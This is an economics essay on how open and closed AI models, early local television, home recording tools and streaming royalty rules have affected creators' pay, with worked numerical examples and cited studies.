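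Two years later, the supply of open models no longer depends on one such firm. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 open-weight models from Chinese companies that would have ranked above the best Western ones if not for two American releases that October. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the gap between the best open and closed models remains narrow, with no sign of widening. That weakens the forecast of concentration among model makers, but not the argument that profit follows scarce assets. According to the same study, the pressure on prices is likely to fall mainly on the models themselves. Margins may last longer in distribution, private data and customer relationships.

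The argument is also weaker for some kinds of model. Azoulay and colleagues note that university researchers kept up with Google DeepMind in predicting protein structures, where the training data were public and the users were experts. They date the first open release of a major image model, Stable Diffusion, to 2022, before any comparable open language model. So illustrators have had an open alternative longer than most users of text models have.

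### When developers choose price and openness together

The commission example takes the open model as given. In reality a firm decides how open to be and what to charge, and it can use one decision to make up for the other. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these decisions as a two-period game. The players are an established developer, a company that builds a product on the developer's model (such as an app that designs book covers), the product's users, and a rival developer that arrives in the second period.

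The established developer moves first, setting a high or low fee per use and deciding how much to disclose. The app company then chooses how much to spend on adapting the model, and a better app attracts more use. In the second period the rival offers its own model at the low fee, and the app company picks one of the two.

Openness has opposite effects in the two periods. Published weights, tools and documentation make the model cheaper to adapt, so the app company uses it more. Some of that material also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later. Experience pulls the other way. As people use the app, the company learns from their responses and corrections how this particular model behaves, and in the basic version of the game none of that knowledge helps with another model. Xu and colleagues call this a data flywheel. It lowers the company's costs and does not improve the underlying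 model. The company stays with the established developer if

k × Q ≥ η

where Q is use in the first period, k is how much the company learns from each unit of use and η is how open the developer was.

The developer's best strategy depends on k. The table applies the formulas to an example from Xu and colleagues, in which the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5 and openness can range from 0 to 1.5.

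| Learning (k) | Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Company's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Established developer |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | Established developer |

When a company learns little from using the model, it is expensive for the developer to keep as a customer. The developer makes the model fully open to encourage use, charges a high fee while it can, and then loses the customer. When the company learns more, it is worth keeping, so the developer restricts openness to make leaving harder. When the company learns more still, the developer charges little at first to build up the company's experience, and can then keep the model fairly open. An open and cheap model may therefore be an investment in keeping customers.

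A rule requiring full openness can therefore backfire. Full disclosure makes the rival so easy to adopt that the developer can no longer keep the customer. The developer then has no reason to set a low first-period fee, so it raises that fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use falls. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss outweighs the later benefit of a rival that is cheaper to adapt.

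A subsidy can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a government pays the app company 0.5 for each use, and the developer's low fee is 0.8. At some levels of learning, the extra use from the subsidy makes the high fee more attractive to the developer, which raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and discloses less. The company then pays 2.0 per use after the subsidy, compared with 0.8 without it.

Both failures occur only under fairly specific conditions. With the values in the table, the openness trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the model's range. At 0.25 the same rule raises total welfare, even though the fee goes up. The bad response to the subsidy appears only between about 0.180 and 0.187. Other values would give other ranges, and nobody has measured k for real products. Xu and colleagues note that the trap can disappear if the company can carry its experience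 over to another model. An illustrator's skill at describing a picture probably carries over well, but a custom add-on trained for one model may be useless with the next.

The economic model also assumes that the company pays the developer's fee in the first period however open the AI model is, which limits how well it applies to open weights. With freely licensed weights, the company could run the AI model itself or pay another firm to run it, and the fee would immediately fall towards the running cost, as in the commission example. The trap is more plausible where a rule requires disclosure but the developer can still charge for use, as Black Forest Labs does with some of its downloadable models.

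### Competition between closed models

A closed model does not necessarily give its owner a monopoly. Suppose two firms each offer a closed model that saves the illustrator $400 and costs $20 to run. If one charges $400, the other can win her business by charging $390, and they can keep undercutting each other until the fee is close to $20. Competition from an equally good open model would have the same result.

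A good closed rival can help her more than a mediocre open one. If the second closed model saves her $350 and its owner charges only the $20 running cost, she is $330 better off using it than drawing by hand. The owner of the best model can then charge her no more than $70, compared with $120 when her alternative was the weaker open model. The next-best tool limits the fee, whoever owns it. Lambert describes the business of making leading models as "cut-throat", with companies hurrying to release ahead of one another.

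The illustrator can rely more on competition from open weights than on competition from a closed rival. The rival's owner can choose whether to offer the $20 fee, and if two firms each expect the other to match any price cut, both may keep charging $200. Either firm can also withdraw its model or buy the other. With open weights, anyone can run the model at cost, and the illustrator can keep her copy even if the model's maker goes out of business.

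Training also costs money. Suppose it costs $1 million, and customers use the model for 10,000 pictures. A fee of $120 a picture brings in $100 above running costs, which just repays the training. A fee of $20 covers only the running costs, so the firm loses its entire investment. Closed competitors therefore cannot all charge $20 for long. Some will leave, and the survivors will raise their fees. An open model can keep the fee at $20 indefinitely, but only if someone will train it without being repaid by its users.

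### Firms that give models away

Several companies are willing to release open models because they earn their money elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that such a firm might get free improvements to its model from outside developers, make its other services more useful, and attract talented researchers. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, has said that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. OpenAI has released open-weight models while keeping its best ones closed.

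Whether a firm gains from giving a tool away depends on what it sells. A marketplace that takes 10% of each sale earns $100 when an illustrator charges $1,000 and $62 when competition has cut her price to $620. It gains from giving everyone the tool only if clients then order more than about 1.6 times as many pictures. A platform that sells advertising gains whenever cheaper pictures keep people on the site for longer, because its revenue does not depend on the price of pictures.

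Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to measure firms' motive for openness. They study 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025, and estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They argue that firms accept the shortfall because developers who adapt a model generate knowledge that its owner can use to improve the next one. The method assumes that each firm chose the degree of openness that served it best, so it attributes whatever present income cannot explain to future value. It therefore cannot distinguish a firm that expects future gains from one that published its model out of conviction or by mistake.

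Their results also suggest that being more open attracts more developers to weaker models but fewer to models that score above about 0.43 on the quality index they use. The best model in the sample scores 0.575. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion from theory in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their game, the owner of an open model gives up fees and gains reputation, and a strong model earns enough in fees that the owner prefers to keep it closed. If both are right, the illustrator will usually have an open model that is somewhat worse than the best closed one, and her fee will be closer to $120 than to $20.

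A company that profits elsewhere can also change its mind about publishing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but released Muse Spark without them in April 2026. On 10 August it released a new open-weight model, and Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that more would follow. Three weeks later Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would publish that model's weights. On 15 October Meta announced another set of weights in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

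Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the illustrator keeps whatever model she has. Its value as a bargaining tool declines if no better open model follows. Suppose the closed model improves until it saves her $500 a picture, while the best open one still saves her $300 and costs $20 to run. The most the closed firm can charge rises from $120 to $220, so the firm collects the entire gain from the improvement.

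## Television and home recording

From the late 1940s, television let American performers who had been playing to a few hundred people at a time reach audiences roughly ten times as large. Half a century later, cheap digital equipment let musicians make recordings at home that had once required a studio. Television mainly expanded performers' reach, while home recording mainly cut costs, so each case tests one of the two theories of creators' pay. Neither tests openness directly, because neither technology came in open and closed versions that researchers could compare.

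### Local television and its stars

Pay among American entertainers became more unequal between 1940 and 1970, but so much else changed in those years that the trend alone proves little about television. Early stations filmed live near their own antennas and seldom used shows from elsewhere, because the pictures arrived in poor condition. A new station therefore enlarged the audience of local performers. Stations opened at different times in different places, so Koenig used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in entertainers' pay where a station opened with the change over the same years where none did. His census data cover actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in the 722 local labour markets that make up the mainland United States.

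The comparison would mislead if stations tended to open where entertainers' pay was about to rise anyway. But the government, not broadcasters, set the order, ranking places by characteristics they already had, such as population. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed stations, found a mistake in its model of how far signals travelled. Neighbouring stations were interfering with each other, and the FCC stopped issuing licences for four years while it investigated. The places next in line therefore missed their stations for a reason unrelated to their entertainers.

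Koenig treated those places as a placebo group. If a local boom had been raising entertainers' pay, it should have raised pay there too, but it did not. He also checked doctors, engineers, managers and service professionals in the places that did get stations, and found no change in how many reached the top 1% of earners.

For the entertainers themselves, the effect depended on where they stood in the national pay scale.

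| Position among all US earners | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers there |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Roughly doubles |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rises by about half, though the true effect could be zero |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Rises slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Falls |
| Bottom quarter | Rises |

One local television station raised the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% from about 4% to about 8%. Rosen's theory predicts this pattern, and the actual pattern may be even steeper. Census wage figures have an upper limit, so Koenig could count the entertainers who entered the top 1% but could not measure how far they rose within it.

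Television also reduced the number of people working as entertainers. Koenig estimates that entertainer employment fell by about 13% where a signal arrived, with a margin of error from about 1% to 25%. Signals often reached areas that had no station of their own, where performers faced new competition but got no new work on camera.

Performers moving to cities with stations could account for part of the result. Census answers about recent moves show almost no such migration, and even the largest plausible amount would explain only a quarter of the effect. Television also produced few new stars. Koenig matched people in 1950 directories of television stars with their 1940 census records and found that about 60% had already been in the top tenth of earners. The trade paper *Variety* reported complaints that television was failing to develop its own talent. The 1940 records fit both Rosen's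 theory, which would explain this pattern by the stars' talent, and Adler's, which would explain it by their existing fame.

### When the filming moved away

After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations could broadcast recordings from anywhere, and filming moved to a few national centres. Koenig used this change as a second test. If local stations had created the local stars, the stars' advantage should have disappeared after filming moved, and by 1970 it had disappeared.

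One of those stars was Korla Pandit, an organist who wore a jewelled turban, pretended to be Indian and appeared several days a week on the Los Angeles station KTLA. Readers of the local edition of *TV Guide* voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition. He tried to win it but failed, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at the openings of shopping malls.

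Pandit could still play the organ as well as before, but he no longer had a station that needed to film someone nearby. His rent had come from a bottleneck in the technology, so he lost it when the bottleneck disappeared.

Television resembled a closed AI service in that performers could reach viewers only through a licensed station, and the FCC decided how many stations there would be. But stations carried performances and did not make them, so their closest modern equivalent is a distribution platform such as YouTube. Koenig's data cover only wages, so they show that stars earned more but not how much of the new money station owners kept. In theory, more licences in each city would have made stations bid harder for stars and left the owners with less, but wage data alone are not enough to confirm this.

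### From rented studios to laptops

Record companies built Britain's first purpose-built studios, and independent studios multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s (Kirby, 2015, *The Evolution and Decline of the Traditional Recording Studio*). Their main machine was the multitrack tape recorder, which records instruments on separate tracks so that engineers can balance them afterwards. Studios competed partly on how many tracks their machines could hold. Most musicians could not afford this equipment, so they or their labels rented studio time.

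That began to change in the early 1990s, when Alesis released the ADAT, a relatively affordable digital recorder. The Dallas Observer's *Will studios go down with the rest of the industry?* credits the ADAT with starting the home-recording revolution, which sped up in the mid-1990s as Pro Tools, recording software for ordinary computers, became an industry standard. Such programs, called digital audio workstations, combine recording, editing and mixing. *Applications and Advances of Artificial Intelligence in Music Generation* (2024) dates their rise to the late 1980s and early 1990s and lists Logic Pro, Ableton Live and FL Studio among the best known.

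The copyright scholars Pager and Priest write that in the mid-1990s, a musician who wanted to record even a voice and a guitar had to rent a professional studio at several hundred dollars an hour, and a studio's mixing console could cost a million dollars. They put the cost of a home set-up now at a minimum of $2,000 to $3,000, which buys a good microphone, a device to connect it to a computer, loudspeakers and headphones. Before adjusting for inflation, $3,000 would have paid for ten hours in a studio at $300 an hour.

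Many musicians spend little on the software. In a University of Oslo survey of 326 people in the music industry in 2023 and 2024, 57% had spent less than 10,000 Norwegian kroner (a little under $1,000) on it, while 20% had spent more than 100,000 kroner. About 38% used a bedroom or another room at home as their studio.

### Who lost work in the studios

At first, software helped the large studios. Leyshon (2009), in *The Software Slump?*, found that from the late 1970s it encouraged recording to split among specialist firms, and that the leading recording centres gained a stronger hold on labels' budgets. The benefit ended in the mid-1990s, when musicians could buy affordable digital equipment that was easier to use. They no longer depended on a studio's machines and staff, and the leading centres suffered closures, redundancies and underemployment.

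Those who kept working often did so on worse terms. Until the 1970s, most producers and engineers were salaried employees. Some then chose to go freelance, because a celebrated producer could earn far more than a studio would pay. Later, studios forced others out of salaried jobs. Watson, in *Running a studio’s a silly business*, reports that Air Studios in London took all its recording engineers off the payroll in 2006. Other studios paid engineers a small retainer to be available and more when there was work, which shifted the risk of having no bookings from the studio to the engineer. Drawing on Leyshon, Watson puts the average starting salary for an engineer in central London at £12,000 in 2005/06, about half of national average earnings.

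Watson interviewed 19 producers and engineers in London in 2010 and 2011. One had worked under a contract that paid for 150 hours a month and overtime only after 200, so he worked up to 50 hours a month unpaid. Another described a steady supply of applicants willing to work for free. Two of the 19 had earned enough from commercial success to build their own studios. The interviews show how the work felt to people still doing it, but not how common each experience was. Watson also warns that some of the claims about very long hours may be unreliable.

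Watson, however, cites American census data, reported by Paul Théberge, in which both the number of commercial studios and the number of people working in sound recording rose between 1997 and 2002. Kirby likewise thinks that Britain has more studios than ever, although most are small rooms that producers and songwriters use for their own projects, and very few commercial studios make a profit. The losses therefore fell on large studios that charged for access to equipment nobody else could afford. In Teece's terms, recording equipment had changed from a specialised complementary asset to a generic one.

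Skilled engineers did not become less scarce in the same way. Pager and Priest report that a less experienced engineer charges about $100 to mix a song, a well-known one up to $3,000 and a star $10,000 or more, though all of them can buy much the same software. The average salary of a recording engineer in the United States was $61,582 in 2022, even though cheap tools had made it easy for newcomers to set up in business. The findings of low pay for beginners in London and high fees for mixers in New York are compatible, because cheap tools mainly increased competition at the bottom of the profession.

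### Three times as much new music

Woodbridge and O'Hare treat home recording as an encouraging precedent for AI. They write that established studios and labels resisted it, but that it led to greater diversity, new genres and wider participation. The evidence supports them on the amount of music. Aguiar and Waldfogel report that the number of new recorded music products in the United States tripled between 2000 and 2008.

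The value of the extra music to listeners depends on how well labels can predict hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated it using sales of digital songs in 17 countries, then simulated the American market of 2011 without two-thirds of that year's new releases. If labels had perfect foresight, the missing songs would be the worst sellers, and listeners would lose $0.51 million in consumer surplus. A more realistic forecast, based on information such as an artist's past sales, genre and label, explains about a third of the variation in songs' success. If labels relied on that forecast, some of the missing songs would have become hits, and listeners would lose $10.09 million, about 20 times as much.

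The ratio of 20 hardly changes with assumptions about how readily listeners switch between songs, but it is much more sensitive to the quality of the forecast. When Aguiar and Waldfogel raised the share of variation that labels could predict from 32% to 43%, the ratio fell to about 8. Real labels listen to a song before they invest, and the statistical forecast doesn't include that information, so the true ratio may well be lower than 20.

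Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that all the extra music since 2000 was worth only $43.49 million to American listeners in 2011, about 14 cents a person, in a year when recorded music sales came to $7 billion. Listeners already had more than two million other songs to choose from, so most of the new ones replaced something almost as good. The same may be true of AI music, which enters a far larger catalogue.

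Most of the measured gain went to producers. Aguiar and Waldfogel's broader measure of welfare, which is consumer surplus plus revenue minus the cost of bringing songs to market, rises by $71.72 million, of which listeners gain $10.09 million. The method treats payments to studios as resources used up, so if a studio had been charging far more than its costs, part of the saving was a transfer from the studio's owner to the label or musician.

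Listeners also found some of the new music. Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, collected data on albums released between 1980 and 2010. Independent labels and purely digital releases drove the growth in the number of albums after 2000. Sales became less concentrated in the top albums, and independent labels released a growing share of the successful ones. More albums succeeded without much traditional radio play. Aguiar and Waldfogel add that new artists made up a growing share of the best sellers, as the theory of cheaper entry predicts.

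### What a hit still costs to record

Pager and Priest dispute part of this account. They disagree with scholars who argue that digital tools have made recording so cheap that musicians no longer need copyright to recover their costs. They reason that if this were true, home-made songs should appear regularly on the charts.

Researchers took several weekly American charts from 2020 to 2023 and looked up who had worked on each song. Among the 766 songs that reached a top 200, they found eight (about 1%) that an artist had plausibly recorded without an experienced professional. The average song in their full sample credited 5.5 professionals besides the artist. The eight exceptions were mostly simple productions. ElyOtto made "SugarCrash!", an 80-second song, in GarageBand, Apple's basic recording program. Oliver Anthony's "Rich Men North of Richmond", which went to number one in 2023, is a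 voice and a guitar recorded with a single microphone.

The 1% figure depends partly on definitions. Pager and Priest exclude artists who had worked as producers for other people, since their question is whether anyone with a laptop can make a hit. Including those songs and the other borderline cases raises the total to 20, or 2.6%, which is still very low. They also concede that they cannot see below 200th place, where a musician might earn a modest living.

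They then interviewed nine producers and engineers and three record-label executives about costs. The figures below are for a ten-song album of commercial quality.

| Kind of album | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Leading artists, top of the range | $500,000 to more than $1 million |
| Typical professional recording | $40,000 to $50,000 |
| Lowest label budgets | $20,000 to $25,000 |
| Artist records at home without a producer and pays for mixing and mastering | $8,500 to $10,000 |

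Pager and Priest estimate that professional recording costs have fallen by only 10% to 40% since before 2000. Studio time became somewhat cheaper, but most of the money goes to people, whose fees barely changed. Digital tools also added work, because listeners now expect engineers to correct every note, and someone has to sort through the many takes that musicians record at home.

The last row of the table suggests a larger saving than 10% to 40%, since an artist who records at home and hires professionals only for the final stages pays about a fifth of the typical cost. Cheap tools therefore saved people a great deal if they did part of the work themselves, but little if they kept hiring the same specialists. Doing the work themselves took more time, however. Pager and Priest quote David Lowery, an indie rock musician, who said that mixing one song took him three days, while a professional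 would mix two in a day and do it better. He reckoned that recording an album itself would cost a band more than hiring professionals, even if it valued its extra time at the minimum wage.

As Pager and Priest acknowledge, the interviewees had an obvious interest in saying that professionals are necessary. The label executives are more persuasive because they pay engineers even though it reduces their profit.

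Another of Pager and Priest's arguments is weaker. They found 52 professionally recorded songs on the charts that had come out without a major or large independent label, compared with at most 11 home-made ones. They conclude that an artist is four to ten times more likely to chart with a professional recording. But they count only successes, and the odds also depend on how many recordings of each kind failed. Home-made failures are probably far more numerous, which would widen the gap. On the other hand, musicians with promising songs are more likely to pay for an engineer, so some of the gap reflects the song and not the recording.

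These findings are compatible with Aguiar and Waldfogel's, although the two sets of costs seem to conflict. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that the cost of bringing out a song fell about a hundredfold, from $1,792 to $19. They inferred these figures from expected revenue rather than studio bills. They assumed that people release songs until the next one would not cover its cost, so they took that cost to be what the least promising release could expect to earn in its first year. The $19 is therefore the cost of a song barely worth releasing, and it covers promotion and distribution as well as recording. A professional recording at $40,000 for ten songs is part of a serious attempt at the charts.

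Entry can therefore become almost free while competing for a large audience remains expensive. Most independents in Waldfogel's data seem to have had less money than a major label but enough to hire an engineer. In Pager and Priest's sample, all 42 songs on small and medium-sized independent labels had professional help. Cheaper recording, distribution and promotion let more such labels try for a hit, but recording on a laptop without professional help seldom produced one.

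### Cheap tools and file sharing

Recorded music revenue also fell in these years, by 70% worldwide after 1999, when Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, appeared. Any estimate of the income that musicians and studios lost to home recording has to separate that loss from the effect of this fall in sales.

The number of new records helps separate the two causes, because they push it in opposite directions. File sharing alone should have reduced the number by lowering what each new record could be expected to earn. The number tripled, so the cost of making and selling a record must have fallen by even more than expected earnings did. Home recording doesn't account for all of that fall, because digital files also removed the need to press and ship discs, and the internet made promotion cheaper.

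As a rough estimate, the tripling in the number of titles would by itself have cut revenue per title by two-thirds, and the 70% fall in spending would by itself have cut it by 70%. Together they imply a fall of 90%. The figures are not fully comparable, because the tripling is for the United States and ends in 2008, while the fall in revenue is worldwide and covers a longer period. Older records also take a share of spending, and musicians earn money from concerts. Still, dilution and falling sales appear to have been about equally damaging, and cheap tools contributed only to dilution.

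Leyshon dates the recording studios' difficulties from the mid-1990s, before file sharing began, which is some evidence that cheap equipment caused them. But Théberge's census figures show the number of American studios and their workforce still growing up to 2002, when affordable digital recorders had been on sale for a decade. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that home recording alone took the studios' customers. The figures are ambiguous, though, because the number of studios also rises when an engineer leaves a large one to open a small one.

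People who have studied or run studios usually blame both shrinking budgets and cheap technology for studio closures. Watson reports that Leyshon cites the fall in labels' recording budgets and the arrival of cheap software. Goold (2022), in *The production of space and the changing character of the recording studio*, links the closure of large studios to dwindling budgets while low-cost technology was spreading. Arne Frager, who owned the Plant in Sausalito, California, where Fleetwood Mac and Stevie Wonder recorded, told the Dallas Observer that technology had changed the business but that the internet had done the most damage.

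File sharing, rather than better tools, may also explain some of the modest fall in recording costs, which Pager and Priest estimate at 10% to 40%. Labels that lost revenue had less to spend, which held down what engineers and studios could charge. According to Pager and Priest, the lost revenue also led labels to cut back on independent music and concentrate on promoting superstars. If so, file sharing held back the newcomers whom cheap tools had let in, and Waldfogel's figures on independent labels understate the effect cheap tools would have had without it.

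### A tool that did not write the song

Most recording software was proprietary, like closed AI models, but it gave musicians many of the benefits of open ones. It ran on the musician's own computer, as an open-weight model can, and its makers charged for the program without taking a share of what the songs earned. A musician who preferred an old version could keep using it, whereas subscribers to Suno's song generator cannot keep using its retired models. Because several rival products were on sale, no software company could collect most of what musicians saved.

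Toolmakers still did well selling to amateurs. Kirby describes a thriving industry that markets recording products to them, and most are hobbyists who do not depend on music for a living. Their spending does not come out of any creator's rent, but it means a boom in home production can enrich equipment sellers without producing many more professional musicians.

The larger difference from generative AI is that recording software made it cheap to capture and edit a performance, but someone still had to write the song, sing it and recognise when it sounded right, and those abilities kept their market value. Pager and Priest also considered AI tools that mix and master recordings, citing a music publication that compared four automated mastering services with a professional engineer and judged the services a viable option for artists. Their interviewees expected AI to replace engineers who did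 routine work in mainstream genres, but not the best engineers.

Those predictions concerned software that polishes a song somebody has already recorded. Suno and MiniMax now offer models that also write and perform the song. Home recording technology never competed with songwriters and singers, so its history is a poor guide to whether they will keep their rents. It is a better guide to the position of a newcomer who has made something good with cheap tools and needs an audience. All the home recordists whom Pager and Priest found in the top 200 later pursued music full time. Four signed with major labels, and two stayed independent but hired Grammy-winning producers for their next releases.

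## Music streaming

Record shops in the CD era had to pay for floor space, so they stocked the records they expected to sell and turned most others away. Home recording had already cut the cost of making a song when streaming nearly removed the cost of stocking one, since a streaming service only has to store a file. Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, says that more artists now bring in over $100,000 a year from Spotify alone than record shops stocked at the height of the CD era, according to That Eric Alper's *Spotify Paid Out Record $11 Billion To Music Industry In 2025*. The same article puts Spotify's share of recorded music revenue at about 30%. A handful of companies now choose what listeners can find, as thousands of shops once did.

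Streaming also changed how listeners pay. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever songs they play, so a newcomer cannot attract them by charging less than a star. This protects the star's rent from the undercutting that threatens it in Rosen's theory.

### The pro-rata rule

Most services divide their royalties by a rule called pro rata:

payment = royalty pool × own streams ÷ all streams

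The pool is the share of revenue that the platform pays to rights holders. Spotify paid out more than $11 billion in 2025, which TechRadar (2026) puts at 70% of its revenue.

Suppose a service has 1 million subscribers who each pay $10 a month and together play 1 billion songs. It keeps 30% of the revenue, passes 15% to songwriters and their publishers, and passes 55% to the owners of the recordings, which is roughly the split in Britain. The owners of the recordings share $5.5 million, or 0.55 cents a stream. A singer whose songs are played 10 million times accounts for 1% of streams, so her label receives $55,000, and her contract gives her a quarter of that. The last column shows what happens when new tracks take 2% of all streams.

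| Who receives the month's $10 million | Before | After new tracks take 2% of streams |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Songwriters and publishers | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Owners of the new tracks | $0 | $110,000 |
| The singer's label, after paying her | $41,250 | $40,425 |
| The singer | $13,750 | $13,475 |
| Owners of all other recordings | $5,445,000 | $5,336,100 |

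When a streaming service divides a fixed royalty pool by share of streams, an artist with 10 million of its 1 billion streams loses 2% of her royalties if new AI tracks take 2% of all streams, even if none of her fans hear them. If subscribers play the new tracks on top of their usual music, total streams rise to about 1.02 billion and her share falls from 1% to 0.98%. If the new tracks replace existing listening evenly, she has 9.8 million streams out of 1 billion, which is also 0.98%. AI lullabies that people play overnight therefore take money from opera singers, who would lose almost nothing if listeners paid for each recording separately.

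The new tracks change neither the platform's income nor what subscribers pay, so labels and artists have a much stronger reason than the platform to want them kept out. If the platform refuses to count them, the singer's label gets its full $55,000 again in both cases.

### How many artists earn a living

British researchers have studied the distribution of this income in most detail. *Music Creators' Earnings in the Digital Era* (Hesmondhalgh, Osborne et al., 2021), published by the UK's Intellectual Property Office, found that the top 1% of artists accounted for up to 80% of streams and the top 10% for 98%. In October 2020, 1,723 British musicians and songwriters, about 0.4% of the total, reached a million streams. According to ArtsProfessional, the study treated a million streams a month as the threshold for financial success and estimated that fewer than 800 musicians and songwriters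 earned a living from streaming that year. Most creators relied on other work, mainly concerts and teaching, according to a summary by Interacció (2021).

A year later, the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Music and streaming* (2022) reached similar conclusions. The top 0.4% of artists had over 60% of British streams. The regulator calculated that 12 million British streams in 2021 would earn an artist around £12,000. An artist with a million streams a month was among the most successful in the country but still needed listeners abroad or another source of income to live on.

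Music Business Worldwide reported that the regulator also looked for excess profits at the major labels and found none large enough to make much difference to creators if shared with them. According to AppleInsider, the price of music fell by more than 20% in real terms between 2009 and 2021, so some of the income that musicians miss out on has gone to listeners as consumer surplus.

Spotify's own figures are more favorable. Its payouts rose by more than 10% from 2024 to 2025, and it attributes roughly half of the total to independent artists and labels. Moderelli (2026) reports in *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* that 80 artists brought in more than $10 million each, 1,500 brought in more than $1 million and over 13,800 brought in more than $100,000. In 2015, only one artist had passed $10 million. These are payments to rights holders, so a singer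 with the example contract would personally receive about a quarter of the recording royalties in her figure.

Complete Music Update's *Spotify dubs itself the “the $11 billion+ growth engine* (2026) quotes Spotify's assurance that a small number of superstars do not take most of the money. As a rough check, if each of the 13,800 artists earned only the minimum for their level, together they would earn about $3.45 billion, close to a third of everything Spotify paid. The true share must be higher, since many of them earn well above the minimum. That is a large share for 13,800 artists on a service with millions, though it leaves room for a sizeable tier of earners below them.

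It is harder to say whether the top artists' share has risen or fallen. Spotify's payouts grew roughly tenfold between 2014 and 2024, so many artists would have passed $100,000 or $10 million even if everyone's share had stayed the same. The number of artists in the British data rose from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, so the top 1% grew from 2,000 artists to 4,000. If none of the newcomers had any listeners, the top 1%'s share would have risen without any artist's income changing.

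A better measure is the number of artists who account for a fixed share of listening. Spotify told its shareholders in mid-2020 that its 43,000 most-streamed artists accounted for 90% of streams, up from 30,000 a year earlier. By that measure listening was spreading out, as the theory of cheaper entry predicts. The number of artists earning a substantial income from streaming has also clearly grown, but so has the number trying to, and these figures don't suggest that a newcomer's chances have improved.

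### Playlists as shelf space

A service with 100 million songs has few places where a listener will notice a new one, and playlists compiled by the platform's staff are among them. In a 2018 study, Aguiar and Waldfogel tracked songs' daily streams as Spotify added them to its playlists and removed them. Today's Top Hits, which then had 18.5 million followers, gave a song almost 20 million extra streams, worth between $116,000 and $163,000 to its rights holders. Editors may prefer songs that are already becoming popular, but streams changed when a song joined or left the list, which is hard to explain by rising popularity alone. Aguiar and Waldfogel also found that a place on Spotify's New Music Friday lists made an unknown artist's song much more likely to succeed.

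Under a strict pro-rata rule, the platform pays out the same pool whoever is on the playlist, so it gains from this power only if it can fill the playlist with music that costs it less. Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026) cites the journalist Liz Pelly's reporting that Spotify commissions background music at a lower royalty rate and puts it on its playlists. According to the musician Damon Krukowski, companies connected with Spotify own some of this music, including the catalogue of Johan Röhr, who has released it under more than 650 pseudonyms. In the example, if 10% of streams went to recordings licensed at half the normal rate and the platform kept the difference, it would save $275,000 a month.

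Spotify also lets artists bid for attention directly. Through Discovery Mode, introduced in 2020, an artist can have a song recommended more often in return for giving up 30% of the royalty on the streams that result from those recommendations. The artist earns more only if those streams rise by more than 43%. If all artists signed up, none would gain an advantage, and they would all receive 30% less for those streams. A newcomer can therefore still undercut a star on price, but the discount goes to Spotify instead of the listener.

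### Contracts, thresholds and who gives way to whom

An artist's contract can matter as much as her audience. A singer who releases her own records through a distributor and keeps 85% of the royalties needs only 2.9 million streams to earn the $13,750 that the signed singer earned from 10 million. The signed singer may also have received an advance and a marketing budget, though labels usually keep an artist's royalties until they have recovered the advance. Cheap distribution has strengthened artists' position in negotiations with labels because they can credibly threaten to release their records themselves. The Competition and Markets Authority (2022) found that new deals with the major labels improved on average between 2012 and 2021, with the average royalty rate rising from 19.7% to 23.3%.

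Platforms and labels can also shift money between artists by changing the pro-rata rule. In 2023 the French service Deezer agreed a new version with Universal Music, the largest label. Deezer counts each stream twice if the artist has at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 different listeners. If these artists have 90% of all streams, every 100 streams count as 190. With the same pool of money, payments to these artists rise by 5% and payments to everyone else fall by 47%.

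Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. In the example, a track with 999 streams would have earned $5.49, a small loss for most musicians. The company said that tracks below the threshold made up about 0.5% of streams, which amounts to tens of millions of dollars a year to be shared among the tracks above it. The signed singer's label would gain about $276 a month, and a label with a hundred singers like her would gain a hundred times as much.

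Both rules took money from artists with small audiences and gave most of it to artists with large ones, without requiring any change in what listeners played. The companies adopted them partly to deal with spam and noise recordings, before AI tracks appeared in significant numbers.

### Half the uploads and little of the listening

AI-generated tracks make up a large share of uploads to streaming services but a small share of listening. Deezer, which publishes the most detailed figures, received about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44% of all new tracks. By October the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of the total on peak days, according to Wendel's company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. About a third of new uploads to Apple Music are AI-generated, but they make up less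 than 0.5% of listening, according to Barmack's *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (2026). Tidal classed 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days as AI-generated, and the vast majority had no streams, according to Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026).

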